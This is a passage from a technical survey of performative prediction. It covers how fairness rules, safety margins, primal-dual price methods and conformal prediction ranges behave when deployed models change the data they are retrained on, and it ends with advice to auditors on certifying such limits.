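A gradual rule restores the fixed point, but retraining may not reach it. If the city adds k minutes for each minute by which the last delay exceeded the limit, each round multiplies a small error by −0.5(1 + k), so retraining converges only for k below 1. At k = 1 the fixed point still has a delay of 1.95 minutes. A larger k moves the fixed point closer to the limit, but the forecasts keep oscillating around the fixed point unless the city also takes partial steps.

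A rule that the operator enforces at every retraining is part of the loop. Researchers have studied this mostly with fairness rules, which limit differences between groups.

### Stable models that fail a group

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that retraining can settle at a stable point and still serve one group badly. An earlier version (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two numerical examples.

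In the first, a service offers everyone the same thing, θ. Group 1, with 70% of users, wants θ to be 1, and group 2 wants it to be 0. Under squared loss the best θ is group 1's share, 0.7, which gives group 1 a loss of 0.09 and group 2 a loss of 0.49. Group 1's share then rises by a tenth of the difference between the two losses, to 74%. Each round multiplies the share's distance from one half by 1.2, and after six rounds no group 2 users remain. The average loss falls from 0.21 to 0 over those rounds, so an operator who watches only the loss sees steady improvement.

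In the second example, applicants have a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they qualify if it is at least 0.5. They can inflate the feature without becoming more qualified, by 0.2θ in group 1 and by 0.01θ in group 2, where θ is the acceptance threshold. Group 1 makes up 70% of applicants, so the most accurate threshold overall is the one that classifies group 1 correctly. With retraining, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.62 and settles at 0.625. Every decision about group 1 is then correct. Accuracy for group 2 is only 0.88, because nearly a quarter of that group's qualified applicants still fall below the threshold after inflating their feature.

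A fairness rule works well here. If every refit must give both groups equal accuracy, the best threshold lies halfway between the two groups' cut-offs, so

θ(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.105θ(t).

This loop settles at 0.559, where accuracy is 0.947 for both groups. Overall accuracy falls from 0.964 to 0.947, but the loop converges faster because each round multiplies the error by 0.105 instead of 0.2.

### Penalties and weights

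Many developers use a softer rule. They add an unfairness penalty to the loss, or give more weight to the group with the higher loss.

A common penalty is the variance of the groups' losses, but Jin and colleagues object that it can make the total loss nonconvex. Suppose a model predicts θx, every case in one group has x = 1 and outcome −1, and every case in the other has x = 2 and outcome 1. The groups' losses are (1 + θ)² and (1 − 2θ)², which both equal 1 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 2. The penalty is therefore zero at both models, even though the second is much worse for both groups, and it rises and then falls between them. A weight of 0.6 on the penalty is enough to make the total loss curve downward at θ = 1.

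The contraction proof requires convexity, but retraining can still converge without it. In this example the data don't respond to the model, and the best model stays near 0. Jin and colleagues report a simulation in which retraining with the variance penalty did not converge. But the task was to estimate a mean, and with a single parameter the difference between the groups' losses is then linear in θ. This makes the penalty convex, so something other than non-convexity probably caused the failure.

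Jin and colleagues' objection to reweighting needs a similar qualification. Suppose one group has the value 1, the other has the value −1, and the first group's share is (1 + θ)/2. The mean is then θ, so plain retraining leaves any model unchanged. They apply distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst-case loss over all group mixes close to the observed one, and find that the model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2. But this happens only if the operator chooses the worst mix for the previous model, because each refit then favours the group that did badly last time and overshoots. Solving the worst-case problem exactly gives θ = 0 at once, and further retraining keeps it there.

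The penalty that Jin and colleagues propose squares each group's loss:

L(θ) + λ Σ pₛLₛ(θ)².

Here L is the overall loss, pₛ and Lₛ are the share and average loss of group s, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The gradient of this objective weights group s by pₛ(1 + 2λLₛ), so a group with a higher loss has more influence on the model relative to its share. A second version squares each individual's loss and needs no information about groups. A third weights each group by pₛ(1 + λLₛ), using its loss from the previous round.

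Squaring keeps the contraction because the square of a convex function that is never negative is also convex. Adding the penalty therefore leaves the curvature at γ or more. It does make the slope more sensitive to the data. If the loss never exceeds B and its slopes never exceed K, the constant β rises to at most

β̃ = (1 + 2λB)β + 2λK².

Retraining converges if ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1, the same condition as for a population with memory but with β̃ replacing β. For forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1 and the loss ½(z − θ)², β̃ is 1 + 3λ. The condition then requires the sensitivity ε to be below 0.5 without a penalty, below 0.2 at λ = 1 and below about 0.06 at λ = 5. With a stronger fairness penalty, the condition therefore holds only for weaker feedback, as it did with stronger padding in the traffic example.

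The third version also settles in the reweighting example, which the theorem doesn't cover. At λ = 0.5, the models go from −0.2 to −0.07, −0.02 and −0.01, because the weights change in proportion to the losses instead of jumping to the worst case.

But the squared penalty doesn't stop group 2 from disappearing in the participation example. It moves θ towards 0.5, yet the larger group still has the lower loss, so its share keeps growing. At λ = 1, group 2 disappears after eight rounds instead of six, and even an arbitrarily strong penalty delays this only to round 13. The theorem doesn't apply, because the groups' shares carry over in full from round to round, so ε is at least 1. Requiring exactly equal losses would hold θ at 0.5 and keep the shares at 70% and 30%.

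Groups shrink less readily in Jin and colleagues' simulations, because roughly half of a group's next share depends on its current share and half on its relative loss, and a floor keeps every group from vanishing. In a mean-estimation task with 10,000 samples, stronger penalties left a smaller gap between the groups' losses. On credit data with applicants grouped by age, squaring individual losses cut the gap from about 0.047 to below 0.04 but raised the average loss. The two methods that use group losses changed the gap by less than 0.001. With a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, all three methods reduced unfairness, but the two group-loss methods were unstable at λ = 0.3 in the 2024 experiments.

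### Effects on who qualifies later

A fairness rule can hold in every round and still harm the group it is meant to protect. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes this as a central finding of research on long-term fairness.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), an early paper in this line of work, studied how a single round of lending changes credit scores. Suppose a repaid loan raises a score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Consider a group in which 10% of people repay with probability 0.9, another 10% with probability 0.7, and the remaining 80% with probability 0.5.

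| Share of the group that gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.3 |
| 20% | +6.0 |
| 40% | −1.5 |

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it will lend only to the first 10%. Demographic parity (equal acceptance rates) helps this group if it raises the share who get loans to 20% and harms it if it raises that share to 40%. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people who would repay, can also help or harm the group. Under a mild assumption, lending purely for profit never lowers the group's average score. They also find that parity and equal opportunity do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

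*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) follows such decisions to their equilibrium. Acceptance may give people resources that help them qualify again, or it may reduce their motivation to stay qualified. In a simplified version, the qualified share of a group in the next round is c plus k times the group's acceptance rate. Without a parity rule, the institution accepts exactly the qualified share of each group. With the rule, it accepts the same share of both groups, which are equal in size.

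| Effect of acceptance | c in each group | Qualified without a rule | Qualified under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, k = 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 60% and 40% | 55% and 45% |
| Hurts, k = −0.5 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 60% and 40% | 65% and 35% |

Without a parity rule, each group's acceptances feed back into its own qualifications, and the gap between the groups is the difference in c divided by 1 − k. Parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, so the gap becomes the difference in c alone. Parity therefore narrows the gap if feedback is self-reinforcing and widens it if feedback is self-negating.

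Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern in a fuller model, for both parity and equal opportunity, when a score means the same thing in both groups. When it doesn't, either rule can break an equality that would have arisen without the rule. Their proof that an equilibrium exists requires thresholds to change continuously with the population. Even if there is only one equilibrium, the system may not converge to it. In their simulations on recidivism data, without any fairness rule, rates oscillated in 29% of 125 settings with self-negating feedback and in none with self-reinforcing feedback.

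The outcome changes again when people respond to the threshold itself. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) assume that applicants make real improvements when doing so would get them accepted. Without a fairness rule, a disadvantaged group overtakes the other in some populations. Enforcing parity at every round keeps that group disadvantaged as long as applicants see the threshold accurately enough, because parity gives the group a lower threshold to aim for.

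This result follows partly from how Xie and Zhang define a disadvantaged group, as one that would have the lower acceptance rate without the rule, even though the rates are equal under it. People who aim for the lower acceptance threshold tend to fall short of the higher one. The theorem also compares a possible outcome without parity to a guaranteed one under it, so it doesn't establish that the group would usually have caught up without parity.

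Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) reach the opposite conclusion in *Dynamic fairness*. In their example, a protected group of 100 people and another group of 200 compete for 50 places, which go to the highest scorers. Each round, a group's average score loses half its value and gains five times the group's acceptance rate. Without parity (equal acceptance rates), any small lead the larger group has grows until its average is 2.5 and the protected group's is 0, even though every decision is accurate. With parity, the gap halves each round and both averages settle at 1.67.

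This equality depends on the assumptions that acceptance always helps and that it helps both groups equally. If each acceptance added only 4 points in the protected group, parity would leave the averages at 1.33 and 1.67. If marginal applicants tended to default, parity could lower the protected group's scores, as in the lending example. The fixed number of places also matters, because it means parity redistributes acceptances without adding any. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out another advantage of an equal equilibrium: having the same share of qualified people in both groups removes the usual conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value.

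### Searching for failures by simulation

An operator rarely knows which of these assumptions hold. The tool *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates the loop under many of them. The developer lists the design choices, such as the lending rule, and the uncertain facts, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. The tool simulates each combination repeatedly until its average result is precise enough, and records how much unfairness rises above its starting level. A regression then ranks the choices and facts by their influence. To save time, the tool can run a subset of combinations that still includes every pair of values. For ten yes-or-no parameters, this takes 12 combinations instead of 1,024.

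In the lending study, She and colleagues ran 768 combinations. In about 17% of them, the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by 10% or more on average. The lending rule explained 77% of the variation, and the gap grew more under equal opportunity than under profit maximisation. Equal opportunity doesn't aim to equalise approval rates, so this isn't strong evidence against it. The measure also counts only increases, so a bank scores well if it starts with a wide gap and keeps it.

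In a policing study, the share of incidents that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots was the most influential factor, explaining 69% of the variation. A police department that used such a system would therefore benefit from measuring this share first.

### When the limit holds but people are worse off

If retraining converges with the rule in place and harm varies continuously, the limit holds at the fixed point (proved in the previous section). The people the limit is meant to protect may still be worse off there. In the simplified model with k = −0.5, parity holds exactly, but only 35% of the weaker group qualify instead of 40%. In the participation example, no gap remains once group 2 has left. Xie and Zhang describe a model retrained mostly on labels it produced itself, which reaches parity by eventually accepting everyone, while the share of people who are qualified may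 fall.

An operator should therefore estimate where the loop would settle without the rule, then compare each group's size, loss and qualification rate with and without it, as well as the gap between groups. If the rule makes a group worse off, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the group's improvement directly while protecting the bank's profit. This requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

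Support outside the decision rule may work better. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising people's chances of becoming or staying qualified after a decision always raises their group's equilibrium qualification rate. In the simplified model with k = −0.5, training that raised the weaker group's c from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring both groups to a 60% qualification rate, whether or not parity is enforced.

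## Enforcing and certifying a limit from data

An operator has to enforce its chosen limit using data that earlier models produced. It can leave a margin before each release or correct for observed violations afterwards. A certificate for the stable point comes last because it is useful only once retraining has nearly converged.

### A margin that depends on the size of the update

The chat filter that passed every check while harm reached five times the cap is a good test for margins. Attack volume was 0.5u² at leniency u, and the cap on harm was 0.1. When the service raises its leniency from u to u′, the harm after release exceeds the harm at the check by

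0.5u′(u′² − u²),

which is at most u′ − u, because neither leniency can exceed 1. The service can therefore choose the largest u′ for which the harm at the check plus u′ − u is at most 0.1.

| Round | Leniency | Harm at check | Margin | Harm after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.079 | 0.021 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.091 |
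| 4 | 0.575 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.097 |

Every release meets the cap. The margin also stops the oscillation because it penalizes large increases. The margin shrinks as the updates do, and the loop settles at a leniency of 0.585, where the harm is exactly 0.1.

The earlier fixed margin, with a limit on each step, is simpler but never gets quite as close to the cap. Smaller steps allow a smaller margin and take longer:

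| Largest increase per release | Cap to use in the check | Releases needed to double the leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.069 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.090 | 15 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 70 |

Both versions need an upper bound on how strongly attackers respond. If the service in the first table halves its margin to 0.5(u′ − u), every release still meets the cap. If it cuts the margin to 0.2(u′ − u), the first release raises the leniency to 0.615 and the harm to 0.116.

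After each change of driving policy, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measure the prediction errors again and recalculate the distance the car must keep from a pedestrian.

### Relaxing a threshold in safe steps

With real data, the check must also allow for sampling error. *Performative Risk Control* does this for a single threshold q on a fixed model. In its lending example, the bank automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − q and sends the others to a human reviewer. The loss is the share of all applicants who are accepted automatically and then fall seriously behind on payments.

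The bank starts at q = 1, where it accepts practically nobody automatically and the loss is zero. In each round it collects n cases under the current threshold and looks for the lowest new threshold q′ that satisfies

average loss of q′ on those cases + sampling margin + τ(q − q′) ≤ c.

It deploys q′ and repeats the process until the threshold hardly moves.

The last term on the left is the same guard against feedback as before. It is large enough if τ is at least γ, where γ is the most the distribution of losses can move, in Wasserstein-1 distance, per unit change in the threshold.

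Each round's sampling margin can fail by chance, so the method divides its total error probability, δ, by the largest number of rounds it could need. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is then at or below c after every release, and the final loss is within a chosen distance of c. The second guarantee matters because a bank could also meet the limit by never automatically accepting anyone.

In the credit-default experiment, applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get them accepted. The final loss had to be between 0.218 and the limit of 0.3, and most of that 0.082 gap was to allow for sampling error. Each round used 2,000 cases, and δ was 10%. With τ at 1 or 2, almost all of 1,000 runs ended in the required range. A larger τ meant smaller steps and more rounds.

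The researchers could calculate an upper bound on γ because they had specified the applicants' response themselves, whereas a real bank would have to estimate it. The bound is the share of applicants who default, 0.432, times the highest density of their predicted risks, 3.20.

The method can also limit the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. This requires τ to be at least ten times γ, because changes that affect only those cases count ten times as much in that average. The experiment with this limit used 10,000 cases per round and still needed a wide tolerance of 0.12 below the limit of 0.25.

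The threshold can only go down, so if a recession raises default rates after the procedure has stopped, the procedure cannot make the bank stricter again. A bank that refits the underlying model has a new distribution map, so it should start again from the safe threshold.

### Putting a price on violations

Some limits have no safe starting point, or involve many decisions at once. A primal-dual method handles these by charging a price p, also called a multiplier, for harm above the limit. It updates the model and the price together. The model takes a small step that lowers its loss plus p times the harm, and the price follows

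p(t+1) = max(0, p(t) + η[H(θ(t); θ(t)) − c]),

where η is the step size. The price rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. It responds to the harm that people actually experienced, which is an advantage over a check on old data, but the correction comes only after the violation.

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, the total excess harm over a period is exactly the change in the multiplier divided by η. Suppose the chat service's loss from blocking legitimate users is ½(1 − u)². At the cap, a multiplier of 2.43 keeps the leniency at 0.585. With η = 0.05, raising the multiplier from 0 to 2.43 takes a total excess of 48.6, about as much as 120 rounds with no filter, so the service should start with a high multiplier and let it fall.

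Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, analyse such a method for systems like power grids, where an operator measures the output continually and consumers react to its decisions. Their guarantee requires

L_Ψ L_ν/μ_Ψ < 1.

L_ν measures how much the data change when the decision changes, and L_Ψ measures how much the slopes for the decision and the price change when the data change. μ_Ψ is the curvature. The condition is the same feedback ratio as before, with the decision and the price treated as one model.

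The objective is linear in the price p, so Lauand and Dall'Anese add curvature by subtracting (r/2)p², where r is a small constant. They add a similar penalty on the decision. The price then stops rising when the excess harm equals rp, so the loop settles above the limit. For the chat filter, harm settles at 0.134 with r = 0.02 and at 0.105 with r = 0.002. A smaller r reduces the violation but makes the convergence condition harder to meet. An operator could offset the violation by lowering the limit used in the update.

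If the condition holds and η is small enough, the long-run mean squared distance from the stable point has a bound with four sources of error. (The stable point here includes the price and the added penalties.)

| Source of error | Effect of a smaller step size on the bound |
|---|---|
| Random variation in the data | Shrinks in proportion to η |
| Errors in measuring the output | Part of the error remains at any step size |
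| Drift in outside conditions | Grows, eventually like 1/η² |
| A maximum price that is too low | Grows like 1/η |

The fourth source of error arises because the method needs a maximum value for the Lagrange multiplier, and nobody knows beforehand how large the multiplier must be. A generous maximum removes this error but increases L_Ψ.

Their experiment simulates three solar units, three loads that respond to price incentives and three uncontrolled loads. The operator sets the solar output and the incentives so that total power follows a moving target. After an initial period, the decisions stayed within a bounded distance of the moving stable point for the rest of the 10,000 steps.

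The experiment is weak evidence for the theorem because it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. By the paper's definitions, μ_Ψ is at most 0.02, L_ν is 0.6 and L_Ψ is at least 2, so the ratio is at least 60 when it should be below 1. The method can evidently work even when the condition isn't met. But Lauand and Dall'Anese plot the distance from the stable point and the operating cost, not how closely the power met its target, which is what the limit constrains.

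The method also ignores part of what the operator could do, because it treats consumption as fixed when it calculates how a decision affects the limit. The incentives change total power only by changing consumption, so the penalty on violations never acts on them directly. The problem is worse in the traffic example, where a forecast affects the delay only through the drivers' response. With a limit of 1.8 minutes, the penalty would keep rising while the forecast stayed at 2.

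*Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization* (2025) describes a way to enforce linear limits without a Lagrange multiplier. After each gradient step, the method moves to the nearest decision that meets the limit. If the limit doesn't depend on the data, this converges under weaker conditions than repeated dual ascent, an earlier method that uses multipliers.

### Aiming for the constrained optimum

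The operator has to estimate people's response before including it in the slope. Yan and Cao do this for the loss, assuming that deployment shifts the data linearly. In each round, they deploy the current model and a slightly perturbed one, compare the resulting data, and update their estimate of the response. They then move the model one primal-dual step towards the performative optimum within the limit.

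Over T rounds, the total excess loss and violation each grow at most in proportion to √T, so their averages per round shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. A run of 10,000 rounds uses 20,100 samples, including 100 at the start. In simulations with a million rounds, the method came close to the constrained optimum even under strong feedback, while a version that ignored how the data respond to deployment settled at a clearly worse model.

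The total violation is a poor safety measure, though, because it subtracts the slack in good rounds from the excess in bad ones. A harm that alternates between 0.05 and 0.15 under a cap of 0.1 has a total violation of zero. The guarantee also applies only to limits that the operator can calculate from the model alone, like the investor's cap on any one asset. An operator could also add the estimated response to the slope of a limit on delays or attacks, but would need a new proof.

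### Certifying prediction ranges at the stable point

Conformal prediction lets operators certify how often a prediction is wrong by turning each forecast into a range. Suppose a navigation service wants its ranges to contain the true delay 90% of the time. It forecasts 99 fresh trips, sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 minutes. Its range is then the forecast plus or minus 4 minutes. If the next trip comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the range contains the true delay at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, although a bad model has wide ranges.

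The trips must be ones the model wasn't trained on, because it overfits its training data and so makes smaller errors there than on new trips. They must also come from the distribution in which the ranges will be used. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Ahmed Mahrous and Roberto Di Pietro prove the earlier bound on how much coverage the ranges can lose at the stable point when the operator calibrates them slightly away from it.

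Let f be the deployed model, f* the stable point, and d the distance between them. As before, L is the most the data can change, in total variation distance, per unit change in the model. The proof has two steps.

1. The operator calibrates on fresh data from D(f), so the ranges contain at least 90% of outcomes on D(f).
2. "The range contains the outcome" is an event. Replacing D(f) by D(f*) changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance, which is at most Ld.

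Coverage at the stable point is therefore at least 90% minus Ld. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, it is at least 88%.

The loss of Ld arises only if the operator keeps the old ranges while retraining continues to f*. An operator who stops retraining at f, waits for people to respond and then calibrates has 90% coverage on the data that f induces, whatever L is. For many operators this is the better certificate. The transfer theorem is useful for operators who want the ranges to remain valid as retraining continues.

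To keep d small, Mahrous and Di Pietro retrain for one set of rounds, average the models from a second set, deploy the average and calibrate on fresh data. With 10,000 cases and a feedback ratio of 0.5, their formula gives 29 deployments of about 340 cases each. At a ratio of 0.9, it gives 177 deployments of about 56 cases each, which would take 44 years at a bank that retrains quarterly.

### What feedback costs in data

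Feedback can amplify estimation errors at the stable point by a factor of up to 1/(1 − L), as the confidence intervals for the one-number example showed. Keeping the excess error rate to a given size can therefore multiply the data needed by

1/(1 − L)².

The factor is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. Without a smooth, strongly convex loss, the factor in Mahrous and Di Pietro's guarantee is 1/(1 − L)³, which is 8 and 1,000 at the same values of L. These are worst cases, with self-reinforcing feedback. Self-negating feedback reduces the data needed, as it did for the confidence intervals.

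They tested the formula on normally distributed outcomes with a mean of 0.3 + Lθ. The number of cases needed to bring the excess error rate below 2 percentage points was close to

107/(1 − L)² + 97.

That is 204 cases at L = 0, 525 at 0.5 and 1,286 at 0.7. The increase is smaller than the theory's factor alone suggests because 97 of these cases are fixed. A second simulation tested models deployed at various distances d from the stable point. The loss of coverage depended mainly on the product Ld and stayed within the bound while Ld was at most 0.3. But L in these simulations is the slope of the mean. For normal outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, the total variation distance grows only about 0.4 times as fast as the mean, so the bound was quite loose.

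### Why L = 1 is not a barrier in every system

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that when L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both valid coverage at the stable point and useful ranges in every possible population. Their proof uses two populations in which the outcome is either 0 or 1. The chance of a 1 is always slightly above the prediction θ in the first population and slightly below it in the second. With 10,000 cases in total, the gap between the chance and the prediction could be 0.00005, so a prediction of 0.5 would lead to a chance of 0.50005 or 0.49995, which no analysis of that many cases can reliably tell apart.

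Yet retraining moves θ up to 0.99995 in the first population and down to 0.00005 in the second. A valid prediction at the stable point is "1" in the first population and "0" in the second. An operator who can't tell which population they face has to answer "0 or 1", which is always correct but uninformative. In simulations of this pair with at least 5,000 cases, the method gave that answer in more than 99.7% of runs.

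The theorem shows that no method works for some populations with L above 1, but it doesn't rule out success for others. Suppose a service predicts the chance θ that a road will be jammed, with θ between 0 and 0.13, and the true chance is 0.2 − 1.5θ. With L at 1.5, full retraining doesn't settle, but moving halfway to each refit converges to 0.08, where "no jam" is right 92% of the time. Mahrous and Di Pietro's advice to reduce L whenever it reaches 1 is therefore too general, because an operator with self-negating feedback can often take smaller steps instead.

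### What an auditor should ask to see

A certificate can be correct and still not cover the model people are using, so an auditor should first establish where the limit is supposed to hold.

| Procedure | Where the limit holds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on each check | Every release | An upper bound on sensitivity |
| *Performative Risk Control* | Every release, with a set probability | The same bound, and a threshold with zero loss |
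| Price on violations | Near the stable point, with a small excess | Weak feedback, or evidence of convergence |
| Yan and Cao's method | On average over a long run, near the optimum | A linear response, and a limit on the model alone |
| Conformal calibration | The model that produced the calibration data | Fresh data, and people who have finished responding |
| The same ranges at the stable point | The stable point, less Ld | An upper bound on L, and a small distance d |

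The auditor should then ask for both the harm predicted at the check before each release and the harm measured after it. A list of passed checks isn't enough, as the chat filter shows. If the measured harm is regularly higher than the predicted harm, the margin is too small or the data behind the check are incomplete.

Most of the certificates depend on a sensitivity constant, so the auditor should see the experiment used to estimate it. That experiment should have tested changes at least as large as the ones the operator plans. The operator should also show whether the certificate still guarantees the limit if the true sensitivity is twice the estimate. If it doesn't, the operator needs a wider margin or smaller updates.

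A certificate for the stable point needs evidence that the loop is close to it, such as small recent changes and a refit that returns nearly the same model. The auditor should also see results for each important group, because conformal coverage is an average. Ranges that contain 95% of outcomes for four fifths of applicants and 70% for the rest still have 90% coverage overall.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a record for each model update that lets a third party recompute the decision. It contains the tolerance and confidence level, the final intervals, the verdict, the number of labels used and a table of results by subgroup. For a retraining loop, the record should also name the deployed model that produced the data.

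The same work divides one error budget across all updates, which matters for a model that changes often. If twenty independent audits each have a 5% chance of a wrong pass, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64%. Allowing 2.5% for the first audit, 1.25% for the second and so on keeps that overall chance below 5%, but later audits need larger samples.

A certificate needs an expiry rule. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how language models from five providers judged venture pitches over thirteen months. A preference for elite education appeared in all sixteen runs, but one model's pattern of effects changed within a year while its name stayed the same. No provider's contract guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, and providers that disclosed changes did so on a website, not in the model's responses. An auditor should therefore require a fixed version and direct notice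 of changes. The certificate should lapse when the operator deploys an update larger than the margin allows, or when the measured harm exceeds the limit. The operator should also name the model or threshold it will return to if the certificate lapses, and provide recent data on its performance.
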